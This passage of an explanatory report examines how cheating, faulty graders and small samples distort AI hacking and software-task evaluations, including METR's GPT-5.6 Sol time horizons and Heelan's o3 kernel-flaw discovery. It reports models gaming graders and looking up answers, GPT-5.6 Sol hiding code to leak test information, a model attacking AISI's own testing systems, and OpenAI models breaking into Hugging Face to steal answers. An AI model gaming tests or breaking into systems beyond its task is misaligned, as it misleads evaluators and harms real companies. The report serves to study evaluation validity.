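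Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that instructions against cheating may have lowered the earlier figures, but CAISI's Cybench prompts did not forbid looking up flags either. Other differences probably matter more. Dreadnode used newer models, gave its agents a dedicated search tool and defined cheating more broadly. It counted a run as cheating if the agent made a search that named the contest, even if nothing useful came back, while CAISI counted only solutions that the agent had found online and used.

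The 37.1% also overstates how much cheating inflated the models' apparent skill, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the challenge without doing so. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a short instruction not to cheat, and again with a strict one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows the number of passes out of 23, where "clean" means the audit found no cheating.

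| Model | All passes, no instruction | Clean, no instruction | Clean, short instruction | Clean, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 2 | no valid run | 1 |

Cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold by the paper's measure, which divides all passes by clean ones. But with the short, three-sentence instruction, GPT-5.4 solved nine challenges cleanly, one fewer than its original total. Claude Opus 4.8 did better with the short instruction than when it was free to cheat. Across all 22 models, clean passes rose from 132 without an instruction to 174 with the strict one. If 174 is closer to what the models could do without cheating, cheating added about 36 of the original 210 passes, not 78.

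This correction is rough. Each model had one attempt per challenge, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four challenges or fewer. Some clean passes may also rest on memorised solutions, since the challenges date from 2022 to 2024. But the results show that cheating can conceal a real ability as well as give the false appearance of one. Counting only Claude Opus 4.8's eight clean passes and discarding its eleven tainted ones would have badly underestimated its ability.

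Developers seldom make even the cruder correction. Of the seven companies whose models Kouremetis and colleagues tested, four publish hacking evaluations, and none of those four reported checking the results for cheating. Anthropic had declared Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In the Dreadnode test, the same model cleanly solved 17 of the 23 medium challenges under the strict instruction, a strong result with room for improvement.

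### A few false passes on the hardest tasks

A small share of false passes barely changes an average score, but it matters much more when a claim depends on the hardest tasks, as claims about dangerous capabilities often do.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, and 1% of all runs are false passes. The model really succeeds in 200 of its 300 runs on the 30 easier challenges and in one of its 100 runs on the ten hardest. It has 201 real passes and about four false ones, so about 2% of its passes are false. But on the hardest challenges, it has one real pass and, on average, one false one. Those two runs would be the only evidence for a report that the model has begun to solve problems that earlier models could not.

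The problem is probably worse than this, because false passes are unlikely to be spread evenly across tasks. An agent that can solve a task has less need to look for a way around it. In the study by Milner and colleagues, Cybench had both the fewest recovered flags and the highest share without support. Loopholes can also be concentrated in a few tasks. If all of CAISI's CVE-Bench bypasses had fallen on three of the 15 tasks, and each task had the same number of runs, the overall rate of 4.8% would have meant a rate of 24% on those three.

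Testers who want to rely on a pass on a hard test therefore have to read the transcript of that attempt closely, even if they estimate that cheating is rare overall. This is feasible because a model passes few hard tests.

### Why a pass can be void for one claim and valid for another

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a 2026 paper, argues that anyone who relies on a measurement must show that it is valid for the particular claim and use. The three Cybench tasks that GPT-5 passed because it could use the web illustrate why. They count as false passes if they are used as evidence that GPT-5 can discover a weakness and work out how to exploit it. But if the claim is that an attacker with GPT-5 and an internet connection could break into a system whose weakness is already public, then the ability to find and apply a published solution is part of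 what the test should measure.

Lee and colleagues point out that human contestants usually begin by searching the web for similar weaknesses and techniques, and nobody considers this cheating. When they added web search to an existing agent, its success rate on an older set of contest challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The transcripts contained 71 attempts to use published solutions. In 63 of these the agent tried to find the flag itself, and in eight it used a write-up to solve the challenge.

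The eight cases that used a published method are more useful to an attacker than the 63 that used a copied flag. A method published for one system may work on another with the same weakness. A copied flag is useless outside the contest, because a blog post about how to steal a company's customer records would not contain the records. So even for the claim about an attacker with internet access, copied flags show little more than that the agent can search. The claim also leaves open how much the model adds, as with GPT-4 and the public exploits.

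Passes from grader gaming need the same sorting. When GPT-4o overloaded the CVE-Bench server, it showed that it could take that server offline, and this would carry over to real servers that are equally unprotected. The run did not show whether GPT-4o could use the intended flaw. It should therefore count as evidence about the risk of service outages, but not about the risk of data theft.

Because the claims differ, no single set of rules suits every test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition for measuring a model's maximum capability. CAISI had also seen agents in its hacking tests use the web for ordinary purposes, such as reading documentation and installing software. It now allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites, but not general web access. These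 limits make a pass better evidence of independent skill, but they make a failure weaker evidence about an attacker with full web access. Running the test with and without general access and reporting the two scores separately would address both claims.

Some runs are invalid as test results but alarming because of what the model did outside the test. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to ExploitGym. The stolen answers invalidate any ExploitGym score, but the break-in was a successful attack on a real company.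 A tester who discarded the run as cheating would miss the clearest evidence of skill in it.

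## How the scoring of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result

METR, a nonprofit, measures how much software work an AI model can complete on its own. One reason is the concern that a model able to do AI research unaided could speed up AI development beyond what people can oversee. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was about 11 hours of work or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

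### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

To find these lengths, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The agent makes six runs at each task, and a program scores each run as a pass or a failure. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to check for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before the scores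 are final.

METR then fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give its original form as

log( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the length of a task and p(t) is the probability that the model passes a task of that length. Each model has its own fitted α and β. A higher α means a higher success rate at every length, and a higher β means that the success rate falls more with each doubling of length. When p(t) is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For example, if β is 0.7 and the horizon is two hours, the curve predicts that the model will pass about 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

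A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so METR compares their times to those of a new hire, not someone who already knows the code.

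### Why a few long tasks decide the estimate

A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so they give little information about the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Long tasks are needed for that, and METR has few of them. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. The additions made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times. But METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

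An earlier result shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the estimate. Only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long.

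Long tasks can also raise the estimate, and by much more. Suppose a model passes 80% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through those two points, crosses 50% at about 12 hours. If the testers rescore some runs and the pass rate on the 16-hour tasks rises to 60%, the curve crosses 50% at 28 hours. At a 70% pass rate, it crosses at 141 hours, although no task in the example is longer than 16 hours. As the two pass rates get closer, the curve flattens and reaches 50% further beyond the data.

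### The three estimates

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating in its time horizon tests as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software.

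METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest number would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the top of the widest interval is more than five years.

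Other choices in the analysis matter much less than the scoring of cheating. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest.

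METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on any of the three estimates. The judgment is therefore less independent than a direct measurement would have been. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that depended on private information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

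### What each way of scoring assumes

Suppose the model attempts one task six times. It passes one run honestly, fails one honestly and cheats in the other four, and the grader accepts all four cheating runs. If the testers score those runs as failures, the pass rate is 17%. If they score them as successes, it is 83%. If they leave them out, it is 50%, based on two runs.

Scoring the four as failures means assuming that the model would have failed them without cheating. But a model may take a shortcut merely because it is quicker, and this one might have succeeded without cheating, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Dreadnode's hacking test once the instructions ruled cheating out. The 11.3-hour estimate could therefore be far too low. It could also be too high, because any cheating that the reviewers missed still counts as success. METR's usual method therefore comes closest to giving a lower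 bound but does not guarantee one, even before allowing for sampling error, which extends the interval down to five hours.

Scoring the runs as successes assumes that the model could have done all four honestly. Finding hidden source code takes some skill, and that skill may be worrying. But copying the expected answer from the code does not show that the model could have written a program to produce it. Counting these runs as successes also raises the pass rate on the longest tasks, where the curve is most sensitive. METR says the resulting estimate is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

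Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that they would have gone like the honest runs on the same task. This assumption fails if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because its honest runs would then be mostly the ones that were going well, and its pass rate on them would be too high. Leaving runs out can also leave a task with no data. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours.

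If the reviewers caught all the cheating, the model's horizon without cheating would probably fall between the lowest and highest estimates. Testers can't narrow that range by analysing the same runs further, but they could do so with new runs if they closed the loopholes or stated the rules more clearly. METR believes that the wording of the task and the instructions in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating across ten categories of task, also found that cheating depended on the framing of the task, the tools the agent may use and the behaviour of the grader. A high cheating rate is therefore specific to the test, and the same model might produce a usable result in another.

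Cheating does not always affect results on long tasks this much. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of lengthy engineering work, had reviewers examine all 2,912 runs by 14 models and found attempts to cheat in 38 of them (1.3%). The grader used its own clean copy of the code, so tampering with it never raised a score. Only eight attempts earned any credit, and setting those eight scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and left the ranking unchanged. Protecting the grader and reviewing every run justified confidence in the ranking.

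### Why surprising passes need the most checking

Cheating was already common on METR's hardest tasks before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), at least 16% of these agents' apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR as saying the agents often cheated in "flagrant and elaborate ways".

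At that rate, roughly one long-task pass in six is suspect, but the average conceals large differences between tasks. How far a tester should trust a particular pass depends on how likely the model was to have the ability in the first place. Bayes' theorem gives the relation in terms of odds:

odds of ability after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of able models ÷ pass rate of other models)

Suppose that 2% of models at a certain level can do a task, and that these models pass 80% of the time while the others falsely pass 1% of the time. A model that can do the task is then 80 times as likely to pass as one that can't. Of 1,000 models at that level, 16 would pass because they can do the task and about ten would pass falsely. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model can do the task from 2% to 62%.

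If 20% of the models can do the task, the odds that a given model can do it start at 1 to 4, and a pass raises them to 80 to 4, a probability of 95%. The test's rate of false passes hasn't changed, but a surprising pass is false 38% of the time, compared with only 5% for an expected one.

Checking therefore helps most where a pass is least expected. If the testers read the transcripts and reject nine out of ten false passes, the probability rises from 62% to 94% in the surprising case and from 95% to 99.5% in the other. Running the test again takes less work but may help less. If false passes were independent accidents, a second pass would raise the 62% to 99%. But a model that has found a loophole in a task will probably find it again, and then the second pass adds very little evidence.

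The weak point in this reasoning is the starting probability, which testers have to estimate from related tasks and earlier models. Models improve so quickly that an estimate based on last year's models can be far too low, and a tester who relies on it may dismiss a real ability. Testers should read the transcript of any surprising pass and, if it shows that the model solved the task without cheating, accept the result however unlikely it seemed.

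### Scoring faults that make models look weaker

The same kind of carelessness can hide an ability. The scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse affected HCAST, one of the sets from which METR draws its time horizon tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list other cases. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. On one hacking test, researchers raised a model's performance by 10% by installing software packages that the test environment lacked.

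Refusals are a particular problem in tests of dangerous skills. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that models sometimes declined a hacking task or stopped working on it, and the grader recorded both as failures. A model that refuses may still be able to do the task for someone who gets around the refusal.

Kirgis and colleagues also reviewed the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test, and found faults in half of them. In nine tasks the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grader was wrong. The researchers had measured how often 13 agents completed a task in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on those tasks was below 2%. The researchers examined only failed runs, so they could find only faults that lower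 scores. The test also had faults that could raise scores, because they let an agent pass some tasks with empty replies.

Such faults also make a failure weaker evidence that a model can't do the task. Suppose that half of the models at some level can do a task, and that those models pass 80% of the time while the others pass 1% of the time. After one failure, there is still a 17% probability that the model can do the task. If missing tools or a faulty grader reduce the capable models' pass rate to 40%, that probability rises to 38%.

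Correcting a test can raise or lower its results. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it also removed 15 tasks and altered 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or they were easy to cheat on. With the new set, METR's estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for an early version of GPT-4, although the added tasks and chance account for part of these changes.

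A score that is void because of cheating is no reassurance either, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### Time horizons in November 2026

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons are now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from different tasks, so it doesn't show which estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was most accurate. It does mean that an honest pass on a 20-hour task is no longer very surprising, and that the passes that most need checking are now on longer tasks.

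The trend is more reliable than the estimate for any one model. When ErnestScribbler tried different ways of treating the human times, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that analysis did not try different ways of treating cheating. If newer models cheat more and reviewers always miss the same share of the cheating, the trend will look steeper than it is.

METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, where success is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing what to test and judging arguments are a large part of research, so a 27-hour horizon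 on checkable tasks is weak evidence that a model could run a research project by itself. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving at the hard-to-score tasks too.

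## One discovery in a hundred runs of o3

A model can have a genuine success at a task and still fail at it nearly every time. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* how OpenAI's o3 found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He also published how often o3 failed, so readers can work out how high a success rate his results support.

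### Heelan's two experiments

Heelan had been examining ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a flaw in it by hand. It was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker who controls what ends up in that memory may be able to take over the machine. ksmbd could release a user's record during login and then use it again.

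To see whether o3 could find the same flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code, covering the login command and the functions it relies on. The model had no tools and could not run code. He sent the same request 100 times. o3 found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66. Heelan counted the other 28 reports as false alarms. These counts add up to 102. He doesn't explain why, but some runs may have produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

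Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and ran the request another 100 times. o3 found the login flaw only once. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, in the code for logging off. Two connections can share one session, and when one of them logs off, ksmbd releases the user's record even if the other connection is still using it. The flaw was real. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, links to the kernel changes that fixed it.

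### Finding a flaw once, at some rate, or reliably

The discovery could support any of three claims: that o3 found an unknown flaw once, that it finds such flaws at some rate, or that a user can rely on it to find them.

The evidence that o3 found the flaw once is very good. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had discovered. The result also did not depend on an automatic grader that o3 might have fooled. One reader of Heelan's post objected that the new flaw closely resembles the one Heelan was using as a test. Heelan had also told o3 which type of flaw to look for. Both facts narrow the skill that o3 demonstrated, but it did find the flaw.

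Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate describes the model, the test procedure and the scoring rule together, so it can change while the model stays the same. For example, in Heelan's tests, o3's success rate on the login flaw fell from 8% to 1% when he gave it nearly four times as much code. If the extra code had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only about 3.5% of the time. The evidence for a difference between models is weaker. Heelan describes o3's 8 successes against Sonnet 3.7's 3 as a two- to threefold improvement, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time.

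Heelan's results do not show that a user can rely on o3. When given the smaller amount of code, o3 missed the flaw in most runs, and only 8 of its 36 reports (22%) were correct. When it was given the larger amount, Heelan estimated the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to notice everything o3 got right.

### What the expert supplied

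Heelan chose a part of the kernel that attackers can reach over a network. For the first experiment, he included functions up to three calls away from the login command, because understanding the flaw required that much code. He tried to follow a rule that an automated tool could apply, but someone unaware of the flaw could not have known that three calls would be enough. His knowledge of the first flaw was less of an advantage in the second experiment, where he included all the commands and o3 found the new flaw.

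He also had to recognise the correct report among many wrong ones. The correct one depended on the fact that two connections can share a session, which he had already exploited in an earlier ksmbd flaw. A novice with the same 100 outputs would have had little basis for picking it out. *Needles and haystacks*, a test of several models by the security company Semgrep, similarly argues that finding a flaw means little unless the tester also reports the number of false alarms.

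But o3 also found a problem with Heelan's proposed fix for the login flaw that he had missed. His fix cleared the reference to the user's record after releasing the record. The new report made him realise that this was not enough, because another connection could use the record in the brief interval before ksmbd cleared the reference. When he reread o3's reports on the login flaw, he found that some of them already included this point.

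The result is therefore a lower bound on what Heelan and o3 could do together. It may be well below what o3 could have done with a better setup, since o3 had no way to test its ideas and Heelan had not tested his instructions.

### A lower bound on the rate

Suppose a model succeeds in k of n runs. The exact lower bound L on its success rate, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the rate at which k or more successes would occur 5% of the time:

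Σ C(n, j) Lʲ (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs succeed. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives an equivalent form: L is the 5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For a single success, the equation reduces to L = 1 − 0.95^(1/n).

| Successes | Runs | Success rate is at least |
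|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 100 | 4% |

One success in one run supports a lower bound of only 5% on the success rate, because a model with a 5% success rate would produce that result one time in twenty. With 99 additional failures, the bound is about a hundred times lower. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on statistics for small tests, notes that this exact method often gives wider intervals than necessary, so the bounds are cautious.

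The same method gives upper bounds. Sonnet 3.5 failed in all 100 runs, but its success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few runs to support the policy claims that came with them.

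### Reporting only the best run

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the tester decided in advance which runs to count. Heelan's runs of the same request are close to independent because o3 started each one afresh. Runs in other tests are less independent. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two models, took two responses from each question template and notes that such pairs are not independent, so it also reports results that count each template once.

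A tester who makes many runs and reports only the best breaks the other assumption. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1%, and the tester makes 100 runs and publishes one success as if it were the only attempt. A reader would calculate a lower bound of 5%, five times the true rate. The method is meant to give too high a bound in at most 5% of experiments. Here the bound would be too high whenever at least one run succeeded, which happens 63% of the time.

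The error comes from leaving out the failures. If the tester had instead stopped at the first success, on run 100, and reported all 99 failures, the bound would still be 0.05%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own statistical calibration.

Heelan reported his failures and chose the login flaw beforehand, so the bounds of 4% and 0.05% apply to that flaw. They don't apply in the same way to the new flaw, because he had not set out to find it. A fair count would cover every run that could have turned up a surprise worth publishing, including unpublished runs by other researchers who found nothing, and nobody knows how many such runs there were.

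### Many tests and many retries

Selection also happens across tasks. If each of 200 tasks has a 1% chance of a false pass, there is an 87% chance of at least one false pass, and the average number is two.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 200 tasks and a total permitted error of 5%, each task is allowed 0.025%. Under this stricter standard, 8 successes in 100 runs still support a success rate of at least 1.6%, but the lower bound for 1 success in 100 falls from 0.05% to 0.00025%. Repeated success therefore protects much better against a lucky selection than a single success does.

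The correction assumes that the successes are real, and more runs cannot make up for a faulty grader. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using short programming exercises. They had models retry until a solution passed a basic set of checks, then applied a more thorough set. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

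A pass that comes only after many failures also deserves more suspicion. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. When it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted ones were wrong. The share was 35% when it took three or four attempts and 49% when it took five to eight. The models were small, and the figures may not carry over to hacking, but the reason for the pattern does. Each failure makes an eventual pass more surprising, and surprising passes are more often false.

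### When a rare success is enough

An attacker may not need a reliable model. At a success rate of 1%, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 299 tries have a 95% chance. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem, found many mathematics problems that a model could solve but rarely did. When a reader doubted that o3 understood code, Heelan replied that if a user has some way to verify the results, it doesn't matter that 99% of them are nonsense.

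Such verification takes little work for some flaws. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a program that detects illegal uses of memory to check reports from Claude models. All 112 reports they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser described real flaws. They also ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 overstates the cost of finding that one flaw.

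Uncertainty about the success rate makes the attacker's cost uncertain. At a 1% rate, an attacker needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, which would cost about $6,000 at $20 a run, the average for OpenBSD. If the true rate were about 0.05%, the lower bound for one success in 100 runs, the same chance would take about 5,840 tries and cost about $117,000. A government could afford that, but a lone criminal might not be able to.

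Retrying is less useful when a person has to check the results. If an expert needs half an hour to check each report and 50 reports are wrong for every correct one, finding each real flaw takes about 25 hours. Retrying is also less useful when a failure can end the attempt for good. With a 1% chance of success per try and a 10% chance that any failed try is the last, the attacker's overall chance is at most about 9%, however many tries the budget allows.

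*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) draws this distinction for hacking. An attacker can develop an exploit on a private copy of the software, test it automatically and use it only when it works. Moving through a victim's network requires live decisions, and one wrong action may get the attacker detected and thrown out. Heelan considers his own experiments much less informative about that kind of work.

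For a task with several steps, the value of retrying depends on how much progress a failure erases. In the model used by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an attacker has a fixed number of attempts, each at a single step. With four steps, a 1% chance of success at each, and 100 attempts in total, the chance of completing all four is about one in a million if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, but 1.8% if the attacker keeps each completed step. The same test results on individual steps can therefore go with very different levels of danger.

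### Exploits and discoveries in 2026

The 1% rate from May 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. By January 2026 Heelan had built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and given them an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. The agents produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. A program checked that each exploit could do something QuickJS normally prevents. Heelan warns that QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox.

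Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) treats exploiting flaws separately from finding them. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen hacking tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Some of these tests count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which raises the scores of unreliable models. But this doesn't explain the jump, because three of the four tests that contributed most to it score single attempts. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview also succeeded too often for rare luck to be the explanation. It turned known flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Even if those 181 successes had taken 1,000 independent attempts,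 they would support a success rate of at least 16%.

Epoch AI found the practical gain in discovering flaws much harder to judge. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious published flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise coincided with both the arrival of Mythos Preview and a large increase in spending on the search. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

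The review also discusses curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose code experts and other AI tools had already searched heavily for flaws. Mythos Preview reported five flaws. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead maintainer, the security team spent hours on the list and confirmed one low-severity flaw. Three of the others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. It may also mean that curl had few flaws left to find.

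The clearer improvement is in the share of reports that are correct. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for securing important software, reports that reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4% as serious. On the login code, 22% of o3's reports were correct. The two figures come from different code and procedures, but other evidence also suggests an improvement. ISRG, an internet security nonprofit, describes AI reports of flaws as mostly unreliable in 2025 and relatively good in 2026.

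People still have to do much of the checking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) emphasises how much depends on people who can direct the models and validate their results. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated that five months into Project Glasswing, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. This delay affects defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to sort through all the reports, while an attacker can stop at the first working exploit.

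Models may also be replacing some of the expertise Heelan supplied. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. They do not report how many such attempts failed, so their account shows that a non-expert can succeed with the model but not how often.

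## An attack on a simulated network without defenders

An exploit usually gives an attacker control of a single machine. To steal a company's data, the attacker then has to find the other machines, obtain passwords and move from one part of the network to the next. The UK's AISI tests models on this longer work using simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called "The Last Ones", which had no defenders.

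### Thirty-two steps to a database

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones as a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. To do this, the attacker has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, reverse-engineer a program and move between machines.

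AISI ran the models in a standard agent program with common hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. It gave them access to the network and told them to attack. It had planted a route to the database, which guaranteed that the task was possible.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. That is only slightly further than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16, so Mythos Preview stood out because it sometimes completed the attack, which Opus 4.6 never did.

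Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) soon reported GPT-5.5's first score, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results from May, including some for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The May results also cover Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
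| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

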